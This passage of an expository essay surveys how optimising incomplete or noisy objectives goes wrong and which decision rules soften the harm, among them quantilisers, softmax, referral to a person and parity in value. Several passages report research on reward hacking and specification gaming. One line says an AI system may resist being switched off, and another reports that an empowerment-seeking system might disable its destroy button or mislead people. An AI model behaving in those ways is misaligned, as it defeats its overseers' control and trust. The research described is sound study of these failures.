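He suggests two conditions instead. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some omitted feature is above its lower bound. If S is the set of feasible states, now including the lower bounds, and K is the set of omitted features, then

for every s in argmax U over S, there is a k in K with s_k > b_k

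The state that maximises the proxy has every omitted feature at its lower bound, so under Minimal Balance it can't also maximise true utility. The condition fails, for example, when x and y have lower bounds of zero, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Maximising either the proxy or true utility then gives (0, 5), so omitting x does no harm.

Missing the best possible state may not matter much if things still improve. Actual Balance therefore compares the outcome with the starting state, s⁰:

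there is a k in K with s⁰_k > b_k, and U(s⁰) > U(s) for every s in S with s_k = b_k

In words, some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and no gain elsewhere could make up for its falling to that minimum. This holds starting from (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it doesn't hold starting from (2, 2). One of Neth's examples is a university department that maximises its number of publications. It might gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing significance altogether.

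His conditions also require less of the utility function. Compactness requires a numerical scale that is fixed except for its zero point and its unit. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, which may be incomplete, and Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best. Someone who doubts that beauty can be measured numerically can therefore still accept the argument.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The first theorem establishes where the optimiser ends up, and the condition adds that this is worse than where it started. The condition is still useful because it replaces a hard question about a long process with one an official can answer, which is whether any employment rate would be good enough if all the jobs ruined people's backs. If none would be, the office should expect that pushing hard enough on employment alone will eventually make things worse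 than they are now.

These results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm arrives. They leave out people who respond strategically to the proxy. The basic model also has no uncertainty. Neth shows that readers can treat each feature as an expected value, but this ignores correlations between features. A machine with little control over the world may never push the omitted features close to their minimum. An office that chooses among three fixed plans, for example, can't steadily lower them.

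### Errors in the scores

An objective can include everything of value and still mislead, because someone has to estimate how well each option scores. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the errors for each option average zero, the estimate for the chosen option will be too high on average, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen.

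If ten options all have a true value of zero and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.54 too high on average. The average overestimate is 0.85 with three options and 0.56 with two. If the employment office's three plans all had a true success rate of 0.60, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, the winning plan's estimated success rate would average about 0.64.

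*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that choosing the option with the highest estimated value does not, on average, lead to underestimating that option's value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error, the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error must average zero or more.

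The bias shrinks when the options' true values are further apart. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the winner's estimate is 0.54 too high, and the winner is the best option 73% of the time. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), whose original paper gave 0.22 for the same case because of a simulation error. With true values of −3, 0 and 3, the bias is only 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time. Shared errors also matter less. If the office is too optimistic about the local job market and this raises all three estimates equally, the mistake doesn't change which plan wins.

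*Goodhart's curse* is what happens when selection error combines with a flawed measure, and *Goodhart’s Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* argues that trying harder can then take people further from what they want. A reader commenting on that post objects that selection error alone leaves optimisers disappointed but still better off on average than people who don't optimise. This is right when the estimates are about equally noisy. In the example with values of −1, 0 and 1, a random choice would find the best option only a third of the time.

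Choosing the option with the highest estimate can fail when some estimates are much noisier than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and has a reliable label. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but large random errors make their labels range from 36 to 60. Anyone who takes the box with the highest label will get 45 coins instead of 50.

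Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, in which the decision-maker combines each estimate with a prior expectation, and noisier estimates move further towards that expectation. Suppose similar courses have an average success rate of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the office's estimate of 0.62 for forklift driving comes from eleven records while its 0.60 for bookkeeping comes from a thousand. The correction lowers the forklift estimate to about 0.54 and leaves the bookkeeping estimate at about 0.60, so the recommendation changes to bookkeeping. If both estimates had been equally noisy, both would have moved the same proportion of the way towards 0.50, and forklift driving would still have had the higher estimate.

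Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. When there are many comparable options, hierarchical Bayesian analysis can supply one by estimating the spread of true values from all the options together. According to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, both the 2006 paper and a similar article the blogger published a year later use this method. An office with three plans has too few options to learn much this way.

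The effect of selection also depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. If the errors are normally distributed, selection causes only a mild problem. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal (formally, if the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), the highest scores come mostly from extreme errors. Among the top scorers, a higher measure then goes with a lower value of the goal, so someone who picks the highest-scoring option may do worse than someone who picks one that scores slightly lower.

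### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. His remark became Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that often go by this name.

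The optimiser's curse is an example of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as unavoidable with any inexact measure, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, with the help of Bayes' rule. Both can be right, because a Bayesian correction can give the office a realistic estimate of the winning plan's value but can't remove the noise or reveal which plan is actually best.

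Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to states unlike those in which people observed the link between measure and goal. It can happen when someone chooses a simplified measure that works well enough in ordinary conditions, and incomplete objectives mostly fail in this way. Starting from (3, 3), the planner's first gains in happiness also raise true utility, so no one could foresee the corner at (4.25, 0) from those early figures. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failures harder to anticipate than regressional ones.

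Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result isn't a perfect fit for extremal Goodhart, because it also resembles causal Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, acting on the world changes the relationship between proxy and goal, as when someone builds so many windmills that they alter the wind speeds used to choose the site. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine also acts on the world, and it takes resources away from the omitted features. The result counts as extremal if the machine is choosing from a fixed set of possible states, but it looks more causal if we think of the machine as moving resources around. Neth suggests that the loss of the omitted features explains why a correlation between proxy and goal can vanish under optimisation.

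Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. A training firm that earns a fee for each student employed at six months might pay employers to keep students on until then. Neither the theorem nor the optimiser's curse covers this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects it to the economics of principals and agents, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can't fully observe.

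### Longer lists and stronger searches

None of these results counts against maximising the true objective, which would take the planner to 6.64. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that better optimisation is worthwhile when the objective is complete. Their theorem supports claim 3, that the objective omits things of value, and also shows that a stronger search can make the same omission more harmful.

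This is a problem for the argument from lost alternatives, because the critics usually want decision-makers to consider more options. If the planner can choose only among (2, 2), (3, 3) and (3.3, 3.3), maximising happiness alone picks (3.3, 3.3), which is almost the best state possible. The harm begins when the list grows to include lopsided states such as (4.25, 0). Selection error also grows with the list, at least when the options are equally good. The officials who annoyed Dantzig used rules drawn from experience, and those rules may have protected things that no objective included. If the employment office searched thousands of possible plans, as Dantzig would have wanted, it might find one that gets nearly everyone into work by putting them all on night shifts in a warehouse.

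A crude constraint can prevent much of the damage. If the planner must keep beauty at 3 or more, happiness can reach 3.58, and true utility is then 6.58, only 0.06 below the maximum. The planner will keep beauty at exactly 3, which fits Laufer and colleagues' point that solutions tend to only just meet their constraints. But somebody first has to realise that beauty matters and find a way to measure it.

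People who pursue targets face the same problem. A caseworker whose pay depends on placements has a reason to ignore the man's back, though she can't search thousands of plans for the one that best exploits the target.

### Objectives that nobody can write down

Neth argues that it is usually impossible to complete an incomplete objective, which leaves anyone applying decision theory with a dilemma. A utility function that reflects everything people value is too complicated to write down and use, while a narrow one, such as money or the employment rate, is usable but open to proxy failure. He applies the point to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He considers revising the proxy over time or stopping when things get worse, but finds that both require people to notice changes in values they may be unable to measure.

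The dilemma is real, but an objective can include several features without being complete. If the happiness example had a third feature, z, with a budget of 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 30 and lower bounds of zero, maximising x alone would give a true utility of 4.8, maximising x + y would give 7.7, and maximising all three would give 10.0. Broader objectives do better here even when they are still incomplete. But if z could fall to −10, maximising x + y would give a true utility of about −2.2, because the loss in z would outweigh x and y combined. The value of an incomplete objective therefore depends on how far the features it omits can fall.

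Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that omitting a value often has very bad results. He calls human value "fragile", meaning that a future shaped by a powerful optimiser could lose almost all its worth if the objective lacked just one important part. An optimiser whose objective left out boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever, and one whose objective left out consciousness might fill the universe with flourishing creatures that feel nothing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this view in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, where he cites Katja Grace's objection that these are quite specific ways for values to be slightly different. Even if these changes would be disastrous, most small changes might not be.

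The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen relies on extremal Goodhart. Two utility functions may be correlated across familiar situations, but an extreme optimiser searches a much larger space, where the correlation may break down. If it breaks down completely, a state that is perfect according to the wrong function is no better than a random state according to the right one. Carlsmith says this argument isn't "airtight", and that its supporters need to explain much more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

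Neth's example shows why that explanation is necessary. Suppose the planner includes both features but mistakenly counts beauty twice, maximising x + 2y. The outcome is about (2.74, 3.74), with a true utility of 6.47. This error lowers true utility by 0.17, while leaving beauty out lowers it by 2.4. The difference depends partly on the budget, because each further unit of a feature uses more of it than the last. With a budget of x + y ≤ 5 and a true utility of x + 2y, a planner who swapped the two weights would spend the whole budget on x and get a utility of 5 instead of 10. So the apparent size of an error in the objective isn't enough to tell how much damage it will do.

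Carlsmith also doubts the argument because it seems to prove too much. People's values also differ, and some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky regards as almost worthless. If any small difference is fatal under extreme optimisation, most people would be "paperclippers" relative to one another, like the imagined machine that turns everything into paperclips. Even someone whose values shifted slightly after reading a book would become a danger by her earlier standards. People might agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended. He believes that many people, given the power to optimise this strongly, would produce a future much better than paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values are not fatal even under strong optimisation, and working out which ones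 might show how closely a machine's objective needs to match ours.

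## Decision rules that stop short of the maximum or return several options

A designer who can't write down a complete objective can still change how the system uses the scores. The system can accept an option that is good enough, choose partly at random among good options, or give a person several to choose from. Each of these rules requires the designer to set something extra, such as a threshold or a margin, and protects people only if the designer sets it well.

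### Accepting what is good enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon described a way of choosing that he called satisficing. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. If the employment office set the level at a 0.55 chance of work, a caseworker might come across bookkeeping first, accept its 0.60 and never find out that the forklift course scored 0.62. But she wouldn't have to score every other plan, which matters if there are thousands. Simon expected people to lower their aspirations when a search kept failing and raise them when it was easy.

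Satisficing guarantees only that the chosen option's score reaches the threshold. This is weak protection against a flawed objective, because an option that exploits the flaw will reach the threshold too. A plan to put everyone on night shifts would easily score above 0.55, and whether the office chose it would depend on how early it came up. An AI system that has to reach a threshold might also build a maximiser to do the job, according to *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. It might do so because maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

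### Choosing at random, with better odds for better options

Softmax gives every option some chance, and options with higher scores get a larger one. With scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the probability of choosing option i is

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where T, the temperature, controls how much the differences between scores matter. Scores of 10, 9 and 5 at a temperature of 1 give probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. At a temperature of 5 the probabilities are 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17, and as the temperature falls towards zero the rule turns into argmax.

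If the scores are right and the choice is final, randomising only loses value, so softmax makes more sense for people who will choose again and can learn from the results. Gavin, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies softmax to how a whole community should choose which causes to work on. He thinks effective altruists often talk as if everyone should join the top-ranked cause. If they all did, nobody would look for causes missing from the ranking, and people would make disruptive career changes whenever two close estimates swapped places. He suggests the community should start at a high temperature and lower it as its members learn more.

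The main objection to softmax is that when the top score is far enough ahead, it almost always picks that option, just as argmax would. If one score is 100 higher than the next, then at a temperature of 1 the odds of choosing it over the next are about 10⁴³ to 1. A badly flawed objective may give a disastrous option a lead this large.

Softmax probabilities also depend on the units of the scores. If the employment office writes its estimates as 0.62, 0.60 and 0.41, a temperature of 1 gives the three plans probabilities of 36%, 35% and 29%. If it writes them as 62, 60 and 41, the same temperature gives 88%, 12% and almost zero. Argmax would pick plan A either way, but a softmax user has to choose a temperature that suits the scale of the scores.

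Researchers have tested softer selection on language models. In best-of-n, a language model writes n answers, another model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. As n grows, the true quality of the returned answer often rises at first and then falls, because the system increasingly picks answers whose scores overstate their quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents this pattern as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. It introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the best strength of selection, and reports that this hedging reduced the problem in experiments. But finding the point where true quality starts to fall requires a way to measure it, at least while tuning the system.

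*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results for models that control robots. Across 60 cases with ten repetitions, it compares always taking the highest-scoring of 75 candidate actions with using softmax to choose among them at four settings. Sharp selection, which strongly favours high scores, picked actions that had been scored too high. Very soft selection made too little use of the useful information in the scores. No single setting was best on both performance measures for every type of scoring error, and the paper calls soft selection a "modest mitigation".

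### Quantilisers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that also chooses at random but puts a firm limit on the risk. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and draws one action at random from it. At q = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth of what people would do.

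Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If D(a) is the trusted probability of action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser chooses it, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of drawing from the trusted distribution itself, provided that no action's harm is negative. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 draws from the trusted distribution is a disastrous action. At q = 0.01, the risk of disaster is at most 0.0001 / 0.01, or 1%, even if the flawed objective ranks that action first. A maximiser with the same objective would always choose it. Best-of-n has a similar limit when its candidates come from a trusted source, because the chance that the disastrous action appears among 100 draws is just under 1%.

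The designer of a quantiliser doesn't need to know what the objective leaves out. MIRI gives the example of a system that is supposed to cure cancer and finds that it can lower cancer rates by giving people some other fatal disease. Few people would try this, so it has a tiny probability under the trusted distribution and a quantiliser is unlikely to choose it. For the same reason, a quantiliser is less likely than a satisficer to hand its decisions to a maximiser, as long as doing so is also very improbable under the trusted distribution.

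However, the guarantee depends on strong assumptions. *Embedded Agency* raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected cost. Lowering q also seems to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. In the example, the upper bound on the risk reaches 100% at q = 0.0001, where the disastrous action may be the only one left. A quantiliser would also have no particular reason to remain one if it redesigned itself, or to make any agents it built quantilisers.

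Another weakness is that risk accumulates with repeated use. With independent draws, a 1% risk of disaster per draw becomes a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 100 draws, while a person drawing 100 times from the trusted distribution would face a risk of about 1%.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines the assumption about hidden harm. He splits true performance into the stated objective U and a hidden part, which he assumes averages no worse than −k in human demonstrations. If the hidden part can never be positive, a quantiliser's expected performance is at least its expected U minus k/q, and no other rule offers a better guarantee of this kind. But people's ordinary actions may also do good that nobody recorded. Suppose half of the plans caseworkers usually choose do a hidden harm of 10 and the other half do a hidden good of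 10. The demonstrations look safe because the average is zero, but if the harmful plans have the higher employment scores, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 will choose only harmful ones. Carey shows that when the hidden part has no upper or lower limit, only pure imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee.

He also ran experiments on three simple games, each with a flawed objective. In one, a car has to reach a finish line, but its stated reward is how far it has moved to the right. A system trained to maximise that reward parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a simulated one-legged hopper was rewarded for leaning forward, so it did so and fell over. In the third, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score points indefinitely.

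Quantilisers trained on human play did better than the maximiser in all three games. The results are more mixed than Carey's abstract suggests when it says that quantilisers outperform the baselines. A quantiliser clearly beat simple imitation of the human players only in the hopper game, and only at q = 0.01. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the one game where the theory gave them a guarantee. In those two games, most of the improvement over the maximiser came from copying people, and ranking their actions by the flawed objective added nothing.

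*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result that needs no human demonstrations. Its agent visits every state, then randomly picks one whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. If only a small fraction of states show a false reward, the agent's average loss compared with the best possible behaviour is close to zero. For example, a robot whose sensors gave inflated readings only in the shower would probably settle somewhere else, whereas a maximiser might choose the shower. The method works when good states are much more common than corrupted ones.

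### Neth's three remedies

Neth considers three other responses to proxy failure and finds serious problems with each.

One proposal is to obey the axioms of decision theory instead of writing a utility function. These axioms include transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Theorists have proved that people who obey the axioms behave as if they were maximising some utility function, so nobody needs to construct one. Neth objects that this gives very little guidance, since an AI system could obey every axiom and still kill everyone. Telling the system to learn people's preferences as well would be no easier than constructing a proxy, because learning someone's preferences is equivalent to learning her utility function.

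Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the change in true utility from a small change in the feature, divided by the change in cost. Their method puts the most and least sensitive features in the proxy, holds the others constant, and repeats. On their imaginary website, revenue and engagement start at 3, and diversity and well-being at 6. If the designers first maximise revenue plus diversity, both move to about 5.2 and the total rises from 18 to 19.5. If they then do the same with engagement and well-being, the total rises to almost 20, the best possible value. Neth points out that the designers would have to measure every feature as well as true utility, and if they could, they would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies at once can help, but they may all still miss a feature that nobody can measure.

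Neth thinks the most plausible remedy is "chill optimization", which means stopping when things get worse. The planner needs only a general sense of whether true utility is rising or falling. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, a planner who started from (3, 3) and stopped as soon as true utility began to fall would keep all the beauty and end close to the best possible state. Karwowski and co-authors (2024), whom Neth cites, similarly suggest stopping early to prevent over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards.

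Stopping in time is harder in practice. Harm may appear only after a delay, or in features that nobody measures. True utility may fall because of a natural disaster while the optimisation is still helping. Officials may have legal reasons to carry on with a failing target, and an AI system may resist being switched off. Neth still thinks this problem is probably easier to solve than finding the right proxy for every situation.

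### Looking just below the optimum

Energy planners use models to find the cheapest power system that meets certain requirements. But the cheapest plan may include a power line that local people will block, and a slightly more expensive plan may avoid it. A method called "modelling to generate alternatives" searches for different plans that are nearly as cheap, in case one of them is better for reasons the model leaves out. Other methods can balance several objectives at once, but only if somebody already knows the objectives and can model them.

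Dubois and Ernst (2021), in *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems*, ask what all the plans in this set have in common. If x* is the cheapest plan and f(x) is the cost of plan x, the near-optimal set contains every feasible plan with

f(x) ≤ (1 + ε) f(x*)

where ε is the extra cost that planners will accept, as a proportion. The computer then searches the set for the plan with the least of some item, such as new power lines. Every plan in the set needs at least that much.

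An invented example shows why this is useful. A country needs 10 units of power from wind, which costs 1 per unit, and solar, which costs 1.1. The cheapest plan is all wind and costs 10. If the country is willing to pay 5% more, it needs only 5 units of wind, and if it is willing to pay 10% more, it needs none. People who disagree about wind turbines can then argue about plans the country can afford.

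Dubois and Ernst applied the method to the European electricity grid in 2050, with a 99% cut in carbon emissions from 1990 levels. The cheapest plan triples transmission capacity and builds 862 gigawatts of wind and solar power. They then recalculated the minimum investments while allowing the total cost to rise by up to 20%, so that governments could see which parts of the plan were necessary and which were negotiable. The method still relies on the model's cost figures, and it excludes a plan that costs 30% more even if that plan is much better in some other way.

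### Prediction sets and referral

When a question has a correct answer that someone can eventually check, a system can return a set of answers with a known error rate. Conformal prediction does this by testing a model on past cases it hasn't seen. Suppose a clinic has 99 such cases and wants the set to include the correct disease 90% of the time. For each case, it calculates one minus the probability that the model gave to the true disease. If the 90th smallest result is 0.8, the system will list every disease with a probability of at least 0.2 for each new patient. A patient with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 gets two diseases, while a patient with 0.99 and 0.01 gets one.

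The 90% guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although a poor model will usually produce longer lists. The guarantee assumes that new patients are like the old ones, and it is an average over all patients, so a clinic could reach 90% with 95% coverage for four-fifths of them and 70% for the rest. The method is also less useful to the employment office, whose records don't show which plan was right for each man. The method deals with unknown probabilities, but it can't show that two answers are both defensible.

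A system can also abstain or refer the case to a person. Suppose a mistake counts as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 10. If the reviewer is always right, the system should refer every case in which its best answer is less than 90% likely to be correct. If the reviewer gets 15% of the referred cases wrong, the average loss from referral rises to 25 and the threshold falls to 75%. The rule therefore depends on accurate estimates of how often the system and the reviewer are wrong. Language models also often fail to abstain when they should.

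Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, test a similar rule on language models that carry out long tasks. At each step the model assigns a probability to every available action. If the probabilities are spread widely across the actions, or the top two are close, the system may get advice from a critic before acting. A narrow margin suggests that the model's first choice may be wrong.

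On a set of simulated household tasks, the success rate rose from 24.6% to 78.3%, with about as much computation as a standard method that never uses a critic. The gain can't all come from the rule for when to call the critic, since the system also retrained itself on its successful attempts. The critic was usually the same model with different instructions, so the experiment doesn't test how well referral to people works. It shows that the margin, which a bare argmax discards, can help determine where a system should put extra effort. However, a model that is confidently wrong will rarely trigger a request for help.

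### An objective that keeps options open

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take a different approach and make people's options part of the objective. Their AI system doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. It considers many goals that a person might have and estimates how likely she would be to achieve each one if she pursued it. If C_g is her chance of achieving goal g, with a discount for delay, her power is

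I = log₂ Σ_g (C_g)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1 and gives extra weight to goals she can reach reliably. Someone who can choose freely and without error among eight goals has a power of log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

The system combines everyone's power in a way that favours people who have little of it. With strong enough settings, no gain to a given number of others who also start with one bit can justify taking away one person's last bit. The system then chooses actions by a form of softmax. Heitzig and Potham recommend this partly because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, which full maximisation might sacrifice.

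One of their results concerns how many options to offer. They model a person who tends to choose the option that serves her goal but sometimes makes mistakes, and who makes more of them when the menu is longer. A parameter β measures how reliably she chooses. The best number of options is then about

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

For β = 3 and ζ = 2 this is about 19. Without the discount for delay, the figures are as follows.

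| Options on the menu | Chance of choosing the intended one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |

So even an objective designed to preserve options has a finite best menu length, which is a problem for critics who treat every lost alternative as a loss. But at that length the person gets what she wanted only about half the time, and many people would prefer a shorter menu. Raising ζ to 4 cuts the best menu to about six options and raises her chance of choosing correctly to 80%. The right length therefore depends on how much we value reliability as well as on facts about human error.

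The same objective leads the system to ask for confirmation before it acts. In one example, a person makes mistakes 10% of the time, and the system would ask her to confirm an order once. In most versions of another example, the system lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because losing its help permanently would reduce their power. The system might also mislead people about each other's behaviour if false beliefs helped them reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham discuss these risks, but they have not yet tested the approach with real people.

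### Is this still optimisation?

Defenders of optimisation can reply that all these rules maximise something. Satisficing is the best policy for someone who loses points for each option she examines. If scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each look deducts 0.005, she should accept the first score of at least 0.9, because another look would then improve on it by at most 0.005 on average. Softmax maximises the expected score plus T times the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. A quantiliser gets the highest expected score of any rule that never multiplies an option's trusted probability by more than 1/q. A system that refers cases to people minimises the total loss from errors and reviews.

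The mathematics is correct, so these rules are no evidence that maximising itself destroys alternatives. But we learn little from the reply about any particular system, because almost any consistent behaviour maximises some objective. Gavin accepts that a perfectly informed community could get all the benefits of softmax by maximising over ways of deciding instead of over causes. In practice, he says, people can't do this calculation well and rely on rankings from a few central organisations.

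The designer also needs to know different things for each rule. She has to know that backs matter before she can add the man's back to the objective. She needs only a set of actions that rarely do harm to build a quantiliser, and only a suspicion that the caseworker may know something the software doesn't account for to return both the forklift and bookkeeping courses. A maximiser could treat "show both plans" as an option and choose it when it had the highest expected value, but the office would then have to estimate how often caseworkers improve on the software's choice and how often they make it worse.

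## Options that cannot be ranked on one scale

Once the screen shows both courses, the caseworker and the man may compare them for an hour and still not find either one better. Bookkeeping offers desk work and regular hours, while forklift driving offers a wage within two months in a trade close to his old one. More data or a fuller objective would help if one course were better for him. But many philosophers think that for some pairs of options, neither is better and the two aren't equally good.

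### A small improvement that settles nothing

A simple way to test whether two options are equally good is to improve one slightly. Suppose a man is choosing between a forklift course and a bookkeeping course, and a local employer raises forklift drivers' pay by £5 a week. If the courses were equally good before the raise, the forklift course is now better and he should take it. But he may reasonably feel that £5 a week doesn't settle the matter, in which case the courses weren't equally good to begin with.

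*Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) sets out this small-improvement argument step by step. A and B are two options, and A+ is a slightly better version of A. All the comparisons concern a single consideration, such as how good each option is as a career.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, because it is better than A. So they are not equally good.
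5. A is therefore neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

The improvement has to make the option better in the respect being compared. A free holiday might tempt the man to take the forklift course, but it wouldn't make forklift driving a better career.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is ignorance. One course may really be better, but if the man's estimates could be wrong by £50 a week, an extra £5 won't remove his doubt. Chang replies with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You have tried both and are the authority on your own taste, yet you may find neither tastier, even after someone adds whipped cream to the pie. The argument is weaker for careers, because nobody has that kind of authority over how a career will turn out. Chang answers that people need only practical certainty, the kind you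 have when you decide not to go home and check the kitchen lights. But she says this is harder to reach when the stakes are high, as they are with careers.

Another explanation is that the options are incomparable, so that no overall comparison between them holds. The philosopher Joseph Raz takes this view, which has the advantage of needing no new relation. Chang objects that reason could not guide a choice between incomparable options, whereas people often choose careers for good reasons. She also offers the chaining argument, which starts with a terrible forklift course that is clearly worse than the bookkeeping course and therefore comparable with it. If the terrible course is improved in tiny steps until it matches the real forklift course, and no tiny step can make comparable options incomparable, then the real courses must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies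 that this argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". The same reasoning could be used to show that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap of sand.

The philosopher John Broome thinks the explanation is vagueness: it is indeterminate which course is better. As the forklift course improves from terrible to superb, it passes through a zone where neither course seems better. Broome's main premise is that if "forklift driving is better" is more true than "bookkeeping is better", then forklift driving is better. Suppose that in the middle of the zone neither course is definitely better, and this is not itself vague, but the zone's upper edge is vague. At that edge, it is false that bookkeeping is better but not quite false that forklift driving is better. By Broome's premise, forklift driving is then better, so the edge is not vague after all. Either the edge is sharp,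 which is hard to believe when the steps are £5 a week, or the whole zone is vague. Other philosophers dispute the premise.

According to Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, most people who write about the subject favour some form of indeterminacy. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, but she objects that people can settle vague questions by decree and cannot settle hard choices that way. If it is unclear whether Jason Statham is bald, we can agree to call him bald and nothing is left to discuss. If someone facing a hard choice declares that bookkeeping is better, it is still an open question whether it is. Her opponents attribute this to regret or high stakes, so she gives the low-stakes example of a teacher comparing two children's finger paintings. Readers who think a decree settles such cases will probably not be persuaded, because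 she offers no independent test of whether a question is still open.

Chang's own explanation is parity, which *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) presents as a fourth relation beside better, worse and equally good. When one option is better, the difference in value favours it, and when two options are equally good, the difference is zero. Options are on a par when the difference is not zero but favours neither, as with the tastiness of sorbet and pie. This typically happens when two options are very different in kind but roughly similar in value.

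| Explanation | What is true of the two courses | What would settle the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | More information |
| Incomparability | No overall comparison holds | An arbitrary choice |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better | A decision about what "better" will mean |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | The man's commitment to one of them |

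She uses "commitment" to mean that the man can put his will behind becoming a bookkeeper and so give himself a new reason to be one.

### What a single score assumes

If the explanation is ignorance, one course really is better, and the office should look for a score that lets its software rank them correctly. No single score is correct if the explanation is incomparability, vagueness or parity.

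Scoring options on one scale requires completeness, which means that for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Numbers always meet this condition, so no scoring function f can reproduce the man's judgements. If neither A nor B scores higher, then f(A) = f(B). The pay rise makes f(A+) higher than f(A), and therefore higher than f(B), so the software would choose his career on the basis of an extra £5 a week.

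Giving each option a range instead of a number doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one option counts as better only if its whole range is above the other's. If forklift driving has a range of 4 to 6, and a pay rise moves it to 4.1 to 6.1, the ranges overlap, so the better-paid job doesn't count as better than the same job at lower pay. Chang argues more generally in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges of value cannot represent parity.

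The economist Amartya Sen showed that maximising doesn't require completeness. He distinguished two kinds of best option in a set F:

x is optimal if x is at least as good as every y in F

x is maximal if no y in F is better than x

The two definitions pick out the same options when the ranking is complete, but they can differ when some options can't be ranked. Sen's example is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Both haystacks are maximal, neither is optimal, and starving is worse than either. Likewise, if the charity placement is worse than both of the man's courses, both courses are maximal and neither is optimal. Software can find the maximal options by comparing every pair and deleting any option that is worse than another, so it would return both courses. Claim 4, that some options cannot be ranked, is therefore a good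 objection to using a single score, but a system can maximise in Sen's sense without a single score.

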